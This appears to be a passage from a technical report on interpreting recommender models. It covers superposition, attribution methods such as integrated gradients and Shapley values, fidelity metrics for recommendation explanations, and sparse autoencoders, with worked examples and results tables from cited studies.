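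These findings are evidence against a simple shortage of dimensions, because a model that leaves dimensions nearly empty would probably not separate its features if it had more dimensions. The findings are still consistent with overlap, and collapse could even make superposition worse by reducing the number of dimensions the model effectively uses. If training confines 30 features to five well-used directions, for example, those features overlap more than they would if spread over 20.

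A direction with a low singular value may still carry information. A taste that only 1% of users have adds little to the overall spread of the embeddings, even if the model stores it perfectly. Some of the apparently wasted capacity may also be useful. When Guo and colleagues restricted the part of DCNv2 that caused the collapse, its embeddings spread out more, but the model began to overfit.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the recommenders in this report. Matrix factorization has only two fields, users and items, and both have an enormous number of possible values. It has no small field, such as one with three values, to constrain the embeddings, so the main cause that Guo and colleagues identified should be much weaker. None of the studies that tried to name units or latents reported singular values for their embeddings.

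### Counting latents

Sparse autoencoders don't directly count a model's features, although each latent is supposed to represent one. Arviv and colleagues used only 70 latents for the 100-dimensional embeddings of their music model and could still name many of them. Seventy directions fit into 100 dimensions without overlap, so this result favours arbitrary axes over crowding as the reason one unit responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that methods of this kind can recover readable features even when there is no superposition.

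But Arviv and colleagues chose the number 70 themselves, and an autoencoder with 70 latents can't reveal a 71st feature. The embeddings might contain hundreds of narrower tastes that the autoencoder missed or merged into broad ones. For films, they also chose the number, using 22 latents for 20 dimensions, which is slightly too many for all the latents' directions to be perpendicular. The angles between those directions, which they don't report, would be more informative than the number of latents. If the angles were all close to 90 degrees, a rotation could have separated the same features.

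Klenitskiy and colleagues varied the number of latents for a layer of 64 units and found that the match with film genres was stable only above about 256 latents. This ratio of roughly four latents per unit looks like evidence of superposition, but it may overstate the number of features per unit, because a latent can't be negative and it takes two to represent both ends of one axis. Sixty-four perpendicular features with meaningful positive and negative ends would need 128 latents even without any overlap.

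The remaining factor of two is also weak evidence. Klenitskiy and colleagues scored each genre by its best-matching latent, and a larger set gives each genre more chances of a good match. Latents can also duplicate one another. One responded to the Star Wars series as a whole, while others responded to single episodes. With 2,048 latents, an average of 102 were active at once, which is more than the layer's 64 units, whereas in the toy model only a few features are active for any input. There are also only about 20 film genres, and 64 dimensions could hold three times as many. If this layer is short of dimensions, it must be because it also represents other properties, such as series, languages and release dates, for which the study also found latents.

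### Whether anyone has shown it directly

Nobody appears to have demonstrated superposition directly in a recommender. Alfasi and colleagues mention it as a reason to use sparse autoencoders, but they don't test for it. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues use, a researcher would have to show that feature directions overlap and that one readout recovers each feature accurately, so a list of polysemantic units would not be enough. To show that the model stores more features than it has dimensions, the researcher would also have to recover more features than there are dimensions.

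This is difficult in a trained recommender because nobody has a list of its features. Catalogue labels are a poor substitute. A probe might recover 100 fashion categories from 20 dimensions only because the categories largely predict one another.

Simulated users would avoid this problem. A researcher could generate viewing histories from, say, 60 independent tastes and use them to train a matrix factorization model with 20 dimensions. The researcher could then check how many tastes a single readout recovers from the user embeddings, and repeat the experiment with fewer and fewer users holding each taste. If the model behaves like the toy network, it should store about 20 tastes when they are common and more than 20 when they are rare enough.

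## Attributing a recommendation to polysemantic units

An engineer may want to know which units put a western at the top of a user's list. Attribution divides the credit for the western's score among the units that produced it. Several methods guarantee that the credits add up to the score exactly, even when the units are polysemantic. But the engineer still has to work out what each unit represents, and a unit that responds to horror, westerns and musicals has no single correct label.

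### Four ways to divide the credit

Take a layer of units with activations *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and a score *s* that the rest of the model computes from them. The simplest method, used earlier on user 7's embedding, multiplies each activation by its gradient:

credit of unit *i* = *hᵢ* × ∂*s*/∂*hᵢ*

For a dot product, the gradient for each unit is the item's number for that unit, so the credits are the terms of the sum and add up to the score. For other functions, the credits may not add up to the score. Suppose a score rises with a unit's activation up to 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the unit gets no credit, even though setting its activation to zero would remove the whole score.

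Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to credit a network's inputs, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline, such as an empty history, and ends at the actual input. The hidden activations change along the way, and each unit gets credit for its own part of the change in the score:

credit of unit *i* = ∫₀¹ (∂*s*/∂*hᵢ*) (d*hᵢ*/d*t*) d*t*

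Here *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. If the input affects the score only through a given layer, the credits in that layer add up to the actual score minus the baseline score, a property called completeness. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the unit gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score. In a transformer, each two-layer network adds its output to a list of numbers that also passes around it, so its units' credits cover only part of the score.

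Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from inputs to hidden units. They called the flow of credit through a unit its "conductance". Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which made it much easier to calculate with standard software. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies it to a search-ranking model, which is similar to a recommender. A unit in that model gets little credit if its activation changes only on parts of the integration path where the output stays the same.

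Ablation credits a unit with the drop in the score when an engineer replaces its activation with a reference value *rᵢ*, either zero or the average:

credit of unit *i* = *s*(*h*) − *s*(*h* with *hᵢ* replaced by *rᵢ*)

This is exactly what that one replacement does to the score, but the credits of different units need not add up to anything.

Shapley values come from game theory. Imagine starting with every unit at its baseline value and switching the units on one at a time. A unit's credit is the change in the score when it is switched on, averaged over every possible order:

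credit of unit *i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*s*(*S* with *i*) − *s*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* of units that excludes unit *i*, *n* is the number of units, and *s*(*S*) is the score with only the units in *S* switched on. These credits are also complete, and two units with interchangeable effects get equal credit. Computing the credits exactly requires scoring every group, and 64 units form about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ groups. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) therefore estimate the values from samples, using an algorithm that quickly finds the units with the largest values.

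The table compares the methods on three small scores. Both activations are 1, and the baseline is zero.

| Score | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| *h*₁ × *h*₂ = 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| *h*₁ + *h*₂, capped at 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

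All four methods give the same attributions for a plain sum. With the product, removing either unit removes the whole score, so ablation credits each unit with all of it. Ablation gives neither unit credit in the capped sum, because either one is enough on its own. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the score in every row, but they can split it differently. For *h*₁ × *h*₂², integrated gradients assigns 1/3 of the score to *h*₁ and 2/3 to *h*₂, while Shapley values assign 1/2 to each.

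*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists "implementation invariance" among the properties of integrated gradients, meaning that if two models always give the same outputs for the same inputs, their inputs receive the same credits. This guarantee does not extend to hidden units, because two such models can have different ones. Rotating the embeddings of user 7 and film D by 45 degrees left the score at 5 but changed the units' credits from 2 and 3 to −1 and 6.

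### An exact sum with a wrong label

The example of three tastes stored in two units shows how a label can go wrong. A user who likes only westerns has activations of −0.5 and 0.87. Suppose each kind of film has the same embedding as the taste for it.

| Film | From the first unit | From the second unit | Score | Score with the first unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
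| Western | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Musical | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The score is a dot product, so all four methods give the same credits when the baseline is zero. The first unit supplies 0.25 of the western's score and the second 0.75.

Suppose the engineer has labelled the first unit "interest in horror", based on the users who activate it most. The user's activation and the western's number are both −0.5, so their product is positive. An engineer relying on the labels would therefore attribute a quarter of the western's score to the user's lack of interest in horror. The amount is correct, but the user's opinion of horror had nothing to do with it. The activation is negative because the direction for westerns has a negative component on this unit.

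The same explanation would also be wrong for a user who got the recommendation because they dislike horror. The three directions add up to zero, so someone who dislikes both horror and musicals has the same embedding as someone who likes westerns. For the person with the two dislikes, each dislike contributes half of the western's score. The true share for a dislike of horror is therefore 0 for the user who likes westerns and 0.5 for the user with the two dislikes, so 0.25 is wrong for both. An engineer needs an extra assumption to tell these two cases apart, for example that each embedding combines a small number of positive tastes.

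Ablating the first unit lowers the western's score by 0.25, which matches the credit assigned to the unit. This confirms the size of the unit's contribution but doesn't test its label, since the result would be the same under any label.

Setting the first unit to zero also changes the scores of the other films. The user had no preference between horror and musicals, which both scored −0.5, but now horror rises to 0 and musicals fall to −0.75. An engineer who ablated the "interest in horror" unit to keep horror out of this user's list would move horror up instead. If the three tastes are equally common, replacing the activation with its average wouldn't help, because the average is also zero.

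The wrong label and the side effects are separate problems. If the engineer corrects the label to "positive for horror, negative for westerns and musicals", ablating the unit still changes the scores of all three kinds of film. If the engineer instead subtracts the western direction from the user's embedding, every score becomes zero, so westerns no longer rank above horror and musicals, which remain tied. This changes the ranking selectively, and it would be just as selective if the engineer had mislabeled the direction as a taste for period dramas.

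The two errors therefore need different tests. An engineer can check a label by using it to predict activations for users whose data wasn't used to choose it, but has to check an intervention by looking for changes in films it was not meant to affect.

Removing units can have severe side effects in real networks. Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to rank the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Each filter is a set of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. Removing the top 30 filters effectively destroyed the network's accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so many of those filters must have contributed to more than one class. Ghorbani and Zou also suggest removing the filters responsible for biased predictions in facial recognition as a quick repair. The same repair in a recommender could change many recommendations unrelated to the bias.

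### Units that multiply one another

A unit's credit can also be hard to interpret because it depends on the values of other units. This is true even in matrix factorization, where user 7's first activation adds 3 to film A's score and subtracts 2 from film C's. But that activation is multiplied by only one number from each film, so its effect is easy to work out in advance. Models that predict ad clicks usually multiply many more values together.

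A factorization machine takes the dot product of every pair of embeddings, including those for context such as the hour or the device. The first unit of a user's embedding therefore contributes its activation times the sum of the first units in all the other embeddings. Suppose user 7, whose first unit is 2, sees film A, whose first unit is 1.5. If the first unit for "evening" is 1, the user's unit contributes 2 × (1.5 + 1) = 5. If the first unit for "morning" is −2, it contributes 2 × (1.5 − 2) = −1. For the same user and film, the unit raises the predicted chance of a click in the evening and lowers it in the morning.

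Cross layers, the main component of models such as DCNv2, repeat the multiplication. Each layer computes

*x*₀ ⊙ (*Wx* + *b*) + *x*

where *x*₀ is the original list of embedding values, *x* is the output of the layer before, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position. After two layers, the output contains products of three embedding values. The effect of one value can then depend on every pair of the others.

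Attention multiplies the numbers from each earlier position by a weight that depends on what is at the other positions. Cheng describes a side effect in models whose input alternates between items and reactions. Suppose a user who likes dogs and dislikes cats has liked a dog post and now sees a cat post. The only earlier entries are the dog and the "like", so attention mixes some of both into the numbers for the cat, producing what Cheng calls a "partially liked cat". A unit that represents liking could be active at that position even though the user has never liked a cat post. Cheng's redesigned models use items to set the attention weights and include reactions only in the values being averaged. In one version, those values combine items and reactions. The redesigned models predicted reactions better, but Cheng did not test whether their units were easier to interpret.

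Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, looked for interactions in models that predict clicks on ads. By their definition, two inputs interact when their effect can't be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one of the two. The product *x*₁*x*₂ is an interaction because it can't be written as a function of *x*₁ plus a function of *x*₂. The capped sum in the earlier table is also an interaction, so redundant inputs interact under this definition too.

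Their source model was AutoInt, a click-prediction network that uses attention. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take one record of an ad shown to a user. Create several thousand variants of it by switching random inputs off, which means setting the input's embedding to zero or, for a numerical input, using the average.
2. Run AutoInt on every variant.
3. Train a small network to predict AutoInt's output from the pattern of inputs that are on and off, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
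4. Find groups of inputs that have large weights to the same hidden unit of the small network, and record them as interactions.
5. Repeat for 1,000 records and count how often each group appears.

The inputs in the Avazu dataset have readable names, so Tsang and colleagues could list the most frequent interactions.

| Inputs | Records out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| IP address, hour | 525 |
| Device ID, IP address, hour | 235 |
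| Device ID, app | 217 |
| IP address, device model, hour | 203 |
| Site, site's domain | 194 |

Tsang and colleagues calculate that any count above 71 for the top interaction would be statistically significant. Eight of the ten most frequent interactions included the hour. They explain that the dataset records the hour in universal time and the IP address partly identifies the user's location, so the model needs both to work out the local time. An attribution that credited "hour" and "IP address" separately would miss this interaction.

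They also tested whether the interactions were useful for prediction by retraining several models with each frequent combination as an extra input. On Criteo, this raised the score of DeepFM, a network that contains a factorization machine, from 0.8079 to 0.8097. The score is the probability that the model ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one, and researchers regard a gain of 0.001 on this dataset as worthwhile. On Avazu, the gains were within the noise, even though this was the dataset with the readable interactions.

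Some of the detected interactions may be artifacts of the method. Switching inputs off at random produces records that never occur, such as a site without its domain, and Tsang and colleagues list false positives from such records as an open problem. The method also assumes that each hidden unit of the small network represents only one interaction. If a unit represented two unrelated pairs of inputs, the method could report a single interaction among all four. The penalty on the weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

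Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, assigned credit to whole groups of inputs. A group's credit is the output with only that group switched on, minus the output with everything off. For *h*₁ × *h*₂, the pair gets a credit of 1, which does not have to be split between the two. An engineer could do the same with hidden units, but it would not make mixed units readable. In the western example, the pair of units gets a credit of 1 for the western, which is correct but only repeats the score.

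### Crediting past items

An engineer can attribute a sequential recommender's output to the items in the user's history, which have titles, without having to name any units. This works if the model computes the user's embedding from that history, as SASRec does. If matrix factorization stores an embedding for each user instead, the only input about the user is an ID. To trace a recommendation back to past items, the engineer then has to estimate how the embedding would have changed if the training data had been different.

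In the simplest case, the user's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of past items. Suppose a user has watched one western and one musical, which gives (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (−1, 0). A new western gets a score of 0.5. Dividing that score by units and by past items gives two very different accounts:

| Divided by units | Divided by past items |
|---|---|
| First unit: 0.5 | The western: 1 |
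| Second unit: 0 | The musical: −0.5 |

If the first unit is labelled "interest in horror", the division by units would attribute the entire recommendation to a lack of interest in horror. The division by items credits the western. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the division by items, because each credit is a dot product between two films' embeddings.

The musical's credit of −0.5 correctly describes the model, because the directions for the two tastes overlap and watching a musical lowers the scores of westerns. The credit looks odd because nothing suggests that people who like musicals dislike westerns. Credits for past items are still correct when features overlap, though the overlap can make them look mistaken.

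Deeper models need a method such as integrated gradients, and then the choice of baseline matters. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, represent a history as a list with a 1 for every item the user has interacted with and a 0 for every other item. The credit of an item is

(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*) × the average of ∂*s*/∂*xᵢ* along the path from *z* to *x*

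where *x* is the user's history and *z* is the baseline. The obvious baseline is an empty history. But then *xᵢ* and *zᵢ* are both 0 for every item the user has not watched, so those items get no credit, although many recommenders also use what is missing from a history. Barkan and colleagues take the histories of about ten other users as baselines instead. If one of those users has watched a film that the first user has not, the film can get credit for its absence. Their method, SPINRec, computes the credits for each baseline and keeps the set that does best on a test of accuracy.

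The credit assigned to a past film doesn't show which of the film's properties mattered. If film A is a horror film from 1979, its high credit could reflect a taste for horror, a taste for older films, or an audience that shares both. Two users can get the same explanation, "because you watched film A", for different reasons. An engineer has to look inside the model again to tell those reasons apart.

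### Testing whether the credits are right

An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects the way the model made its decision. Barkan and colleagues, citing Koenigstein's 2025 paper *Without Fidelity, Explanations Are Just Stories*, warn that explanations without fidelity can seem plausible and still not reveal the model's reasoning. Researchers usually measure fidelity by removing the items with the highest credits from a user's history and running the model again. If the credits are right, the recommended item should rank lower.

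The older metrics remove a fixed percentage of the history at each step and average the results over all the steps. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, found three faults with this. It mixes items that support the recommendation with items that count against it. It averages over the whole history, while a useful explanation names only a few items. And the number of items removed depends on the length of the user's history, since a tenth is ten films for someone who has watched 100 and one film for someone who has watched ten.

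Baklanov and colleagues propose removing a fixed number of supporting items instead. Barkan and colleagues used the resulting metrics to compare ten methods on three recommenders. One metric is the share of users whose recommended film stays in the top five after the films most credited for the recommendation are removed, so a lower share is better. The table shows the results on MovieLens-1M with four films removed.

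| Method | Matrix factorization | Variational autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 91% | 69% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| Similarity to the recommended film | 95% | 91% | 76% |
| SHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 99% | 98% | 93% |

(A variational autoencoder compresses a user's history into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it with recommendations added. The matrix factorization model here computes the user's embedding from the history.)

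For matrix factorization, removing the four films picked by even the best method left the recommendation in the top five for 91% of users and kept 94% of its original score. Yet those four films alone produced 88% of the score. The likely reason is redundancy, as in the capped sum. If a user has watched dozens of similar films, any few of them are enough to produce most of the score. "Because you watched these four films" is then true only in the sense that those films were enough, since the user would probably have received the same recommendation without them.

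The older metric makes the differences between methods look much larger. On matrix factorization, SPINRec scores 0.41 and SHAP 0.81 on the older metric, compared with 0.91 and 0.99 on the newer one. Much of the older gap comes from steps at which most of the user's history has already been removed, so it is weak evidence about the quality of a short explanation.

SPINRec also has an advantage in these comparisons because it tries several baselines and keeps the credits that score best on a fidelity metric. An engineer can legitimately do the same in practice, since the search requires only the model, but the metric is then no longer an independent check. The results for integrated gradients with an empty baseline are fairer evidence for path methods in general, because that method doesn't choose among baselines. It still beat the similarity rule on all three models.

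A later reproduction supports part of the ranking. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested eleven methods on six recommenders. Four of the methods also appear in the study by Barkan and colleagues. On matrix factorization with MovieLens-1M, when the older metric tracked the top five, it ranked those four in the same order in both studies. LXR, which trains a separate network to produce the credits, came first and SHAP came last.

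Nguyen and colleagues also measured how many items a method has to remove to push a recommendation out of the top three. On MovieLens-1M, LXR succeeded 81% of the time and removed about 11 films on average. ACCENT, which estimates the influence of each past item, succeeded 18% of the time and removed about one film. On LightGCN with the larger datasets, the two most effective methods removed tens of thousands of links from the user-item graph, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

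### Attribution over time

*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on models that read a user's history in order. One task was to predict whether a Kuaishou user would watch a video for at least 18 seconds, given the last 100 or 1,000 videos. The other was to predict the next film on MovieLens-1M from the last 200.

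Removing items from a history can give a model inputs unlike its training data, which alone may lower its output. Pandey and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. They trained the first on complete histories and used it to compute the credits. They trained the second on histories in which each item had a 5% chance of being blank. They then sorted each history by credit, split it into 20 groups, blanked one group at a time and recorded the second model's prediction. The score is the correlation between a group's average credit and the predicted probability without that group. A score of −1 is ideal, because blanking the items with the most credit should lower the prediction most. Random credits give a score of about 0.

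| Model | Method | 100 videos | 1,000 videos | 200 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| Convolutional network | LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Plain transformer | Attention weights | 0.93 | 0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain transformer | Attention × gradient | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Attention weights | 0.38 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| SASRec | Attention × gradient | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |

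(LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for histories with random items removed.)

Attention weights alone are a poor guide to which videos a prediction depends on. In the plain transformer with 100 videos, removing the videos with the most attention lowered the prediction least. Multiplying the weights by their gradients fixed this in most cases. The benchmark's broader conclusion, that gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients are the most faithful, has weaker support. The benchmark tested integrated gradients only on the convolutional network and tested only the two attention methods on the transformers, so it never compared them on the same model.

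The correlations also look stronger than they would for single users, because each one uses 20 averages over the whole test set. The test also measures whether credits from one model predict the behaviour of another, which has the same design but could rely on different items.

This benchmark's results also depend on the arbitrary axes of the embedding. Integrated gradients gives a credit to every unit in each past item's embedding, and Pandey and colleagues combine an item's credits by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For user 7 and film D, the credits 2 and 3 combine to 3.6, but the credits on the rotated axes, −1 and 6, combine to 6.1. Where a model learns its embeddings, a rotation could therefore change which past item appears most important without changing any prediction. Squaring also removes the signs, so an item that lowered the prediction can look like one that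 raised it. Adding the credits avoids both problems, since the total keeps its sign and is 5 on either set of axes.

In *Explainability-Guided History Distillation for Efficient Sequential Recommendation*, Pandey, Shah and colleagues (2026) did run integrated gradients on transformers. They kept only the past items with the most credit and gave the shortened history to the same model without retraining it. They repeated this for many history lengths and averaged the ranking quality, scaled so that the full history scores 1.

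| Items kept in SASRec | MovieLens-1M | Kuaishou, 500 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Most credit from integrated gradients | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Most recent | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.90 |

On Kuaishou, the shortened histories gave better predictions than the full ones. On MovieLens, choosing films by credit did no better than keeping the latest ones, perhaps because recent films are the most informative there. These comparisons test how useful the credits are for prediction, which can differ from how faithfully they describe the model. If a model relies on an accidental click, a faithful method should give that click a lot of credit, even though dropping it would help prediction.

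## Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

A recommender's units often have no single meaning, so researchers have tried to interpret the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. Each latent measures how much of one learned direction the activations contain, and most latents are at or near zero for any given user or item. Researchers train the SAE after the recommender, which stays unchanged.

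### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design, which comes from research on language models. It has two steps:

1. The encoder computes the latents, *z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the list of activations. Each latent is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, with negative results set to zero.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations, *x*′ = *W*′*z* + *b*′. Each column of *W*′ is the direction that belongs to one latent.

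Training reduces ‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …). The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents small or at zero.

In the earlier example, an embedding with two units stores tastes for horror, westerns and musicals in directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an autoencoder has three latents and uses those directions in both its encoder and decoder. For a user who likes only westerns, the embedding is (−0.5, 0.87), the latents are 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly. An engineer reading the latents would no longer mistake the −0.5 in the first unit for a dislike of horror.

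For a user who likes westerns and musicals, the latents are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The nonzero latents match the user's tastes, but the decoder returns (−0.5, 0) instead of (−1, 0). A user who dislikes horror and musicals has the same embedding as a western fan and, since latents can't be negative, also appears to like westerns.

The penalty makes the latents line up with tastes. A horror fan's embedding is (1, 0), which a latent in the horror direction can represent with the single value 1. Two perpendicular latents, each 45 degrees from that direction, could rebuild the embedding just as well, but each would need a value of 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If many users' embeddings lie in the horror direction, a latent in that direction gives the lowest penalty. The penalty also makes the latents' values too small. With a decoder direction of length 1, the loss for the horror fan is (1 − *z*)² + *λz*,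 which is lowest at *z* = 1 − *λ*/2.

The orientation of the recommender's axes is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which latents a sparse autoencoder can learn. Rotating every embedding, and the autoencoder's weights to match, leaves the latents and the loss unchanged. Stretching an axis does change the squared error, so the latents can still depend on how the recommender's training scaled its embeddings.

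### Variants used on recommenders

The weight of the L1 penalty is hard to set. Klenitskiy and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, which left 102 of 2,048 latents active on average. At 0.2 only 29 were active, and at 0.3 only 9. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained 288 autoencoders on models that compress a user's history into an embedding and then expand it into recommendations. They found that even small errors in the L1 weight could ruin either the sparsity of the latents or the accuracy of the rebuilt embeddings.

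Wang and colleagues preferred Top-k, which keeps the *k* largest latents (8 of 1,024 in their case) and sets the rest to zero. This removes the need for an L1 penalty, but a latent that never reaches the top eight gets no corrections from the main loss and may stay inactive, or "dead", permanently. They therefore add an auxiliary loss that trains some of the dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activations that the eight active latents missed. Raising *k* generally gave more accurate reconstructions but fewer latents with reliable names.

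Arviv and colleagues avoid Top-k because of dead latents. They combine an L1 penalty with a second one, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that pushes each latent's average activation *p* towards a small target *ρ*:

*ρ* ln(*ρ*/*p*) + (1 − *ρ*) ln((1 − *ρ*)/(1 − *p*))

With a target of 0.05, the penalty is 0 for an average of 0.05, about 0.49 for an average of 0.5, and about 0.15 for an average of 0.001. It therefore discourages latents that are almost never active as well as those active too often. But a latent that equals 1 for 5% of items and 0 for the rest has the same average as one that equals 0.05 for every item, so this penalty doesn't distinguish them. The L1 penalty is also the same for both, so any preference for the sparser one has to come from the reconstruction error.

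Their main addition is a loss computed through the recommender. They pass the rebuilt embeddings of a user and an item through the frozen recommender and penalize the squared difference between the new score and the original. Suppose film A's embedding is (1.5, 0.5) and user 7's is (2, 1), which gives a score of 3.5. If the autoencoder rebuilds the film's embedding as (1.7, 0.1), the score is still 3.5. If it rebuilds the embedding as (1.9, 0.7), the squared error in the embedding is the same, but the score rises to 4.5, so the additional loss penalizes only this second error.

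In a large set of latents, a broad feature can split into several narrow ones, or a narrow latent can absorb part of a broad one. For example, if a latent for slasher films already includes the horror direction, the horror latent can stay at zero for slashers, which lowers the L1 penalty. An engineer would then find that the "horror" latent doesn't activate for some obvious horror films.

Alfasi and colleagues try to prevent this with a Matryoshka autoencoder. They number the latents from 0 to 49 and rebuild each item's embedding ten times, using the first 5 latents, then the first 10, and so on up to all 50. The loss is the sum of the errors of all ten versions. Because the first five latents have to give a reasonable reconstruction without the others, they should learn broad features, and later ones should learn the details. Arviv and colleagues also tried nesting, with four levels. Nesting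 made little difference for films, but for music the early latents responded to large audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones to niches such as Nordic melodic death metal.

| Study | Recommenders | Units | Latents | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, BERT4Rec | 64 | 2,048 | L1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Matrix factorization, LightGCN, SASRec, TiMiRec | 64 | 1,024 | Top 8 |
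| Arviv and colleagues | Matrix factorization, neural collaborative filtering | 20 or 100 | 22 or 70 | L1 and KL |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorization | 20 | 50 | L1 and KL, nested |
| Spišák and colleagues | ELSA, MultVAE | 1,024 | 8,192 | Top 16 |

(The last row describes the autoencoders that Spišák and colleagues used for labelling. ELSA is a linear model, and MultVAE is a variational autoencoder.)

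### Latents that match catalogue labels

Klenitskiy and colleagues repeated their comparison with genre labels, this time choosing the latent with the highest correlation for each genre. On MovieLens-20M, the average correlation rose from 0.20 for raw units to 0.44 for latents in GPTRec, and from 0.14 to 0.29 in BERT4Rec. On the music dataset, it rose from 0.16 to 0.32. The table shows some of the film genres for GPTRec. Sensitivity is the share of a genre's data points on which the latent is active.

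| Genre | Share of data points | Correlation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 7% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Science fiction | 18% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Animation | 8% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Film noir | 1% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Drama | 47% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Crime | 20% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The latents matched every film genre except Adventure better than the raw units did. The improvement was especially clear for rare genres such as film noir, documentaries and westerns. The latents matched labels for people even better than genres, whereas the raw units had matched them less well. The best latents had an average correlation of 0.51 with actors, 0.52 with directors, 0.35 with production companies and 0.22 with countries.

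Broad genres score poorly partly because the latents are sparse. An average latent in this autoencoder is active on about 5% of the data points. Suppose a latent were 1 on 5% of the points, all of them dramas, and 0 everywhere else. Its correlation with "Drama" would be only 0.24, because it would miss most dramas. The same problem probably explains the low correlation for pop music, which makes up 45% of the music data. The best latent for pop had a correlation of 0.23, and a raw unit did much better. Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that the latents capture only parts of such a broad genre.

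Even the horror latent is active on many films without the horror label. If its activations are generally at least as strong on horror films as on others, we can estimate from its sensitivity and its area under the ROC curve (0.919) that it is active on at least 5% of the data points without the label. These are 14 times as numerous as the data points with the label, so at least two-fifths of the latent's activations would be on films that the catalogue doesn't call horror. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that for every genre they examined, the share of films with the right label rose as the activation grew, so "horror" describes this latent well only when it is strongly active.

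Choosing the best latent for every label also assigns latents to labels for which the model has no suitable one. In BERT4Rec, the latent chosen for westerns had a correlation of only 0.16, and changing it mainly affected how many war films the model recommended. Some genres share a latent. In GPTRec, one latent was the best match for both Animation and Children, and another for both Thriller and Mystery.

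Spišák and colleagues used the tags that MovieLens users write, which are more varied than genres. They passed each film through the model as if it were a user's entire history, recorded which latents were active, and combined the results for all the films with a given tag. They measured how far each tag's pattern of latents differed from the average. "Quentin Tarantino" was among the five most distinctive tags in all three models they tested, and "James Bond" and "Coen brothers" were among the top five in two. The least distinctive were "boring" and "BD-R", a type of disc.

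This ranking makes sense, but it partly reflects how many films have each tag. Each film activates at most 16 of the 8,192 latents, so ten films that share a tag can activate at most 160 latents in total. The tag's pattern would look distinctive even if the latents were meaningless. A comparison with random groups of ten films would show how much of the result comes from the tag.

### The purity of the top items

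Arviv and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.5 name each latent from its top items. They then calculated each latent's purity, the share of its top items with the matching label in the dataset. The table shows selected results for films, plus country and metal from the music data.

| Concept | Matrix factorization, top 10 | Matrix factorization, top 50 | Neural collaborative filtering, top 10 | Neural collaborative filtering, top 50 |
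|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Comedy | 100% | 100% | 90% | 66% |
| Drama | 100% | 98% | 80% | 65% |
| Animation | 40% | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| Crime | 80% | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| Action | 90% | 60% | None found | None found |
| Metal | 100% | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Country | 100% | 56% | 100% | 40% |

Other latents combined a genre with a period. In the matrix factorization model, 94% of the top 50 films for the "90's Action" latent matched that concept. In both models, nearly all latents with high purity in their top ten were at least half as pure in their top 50.

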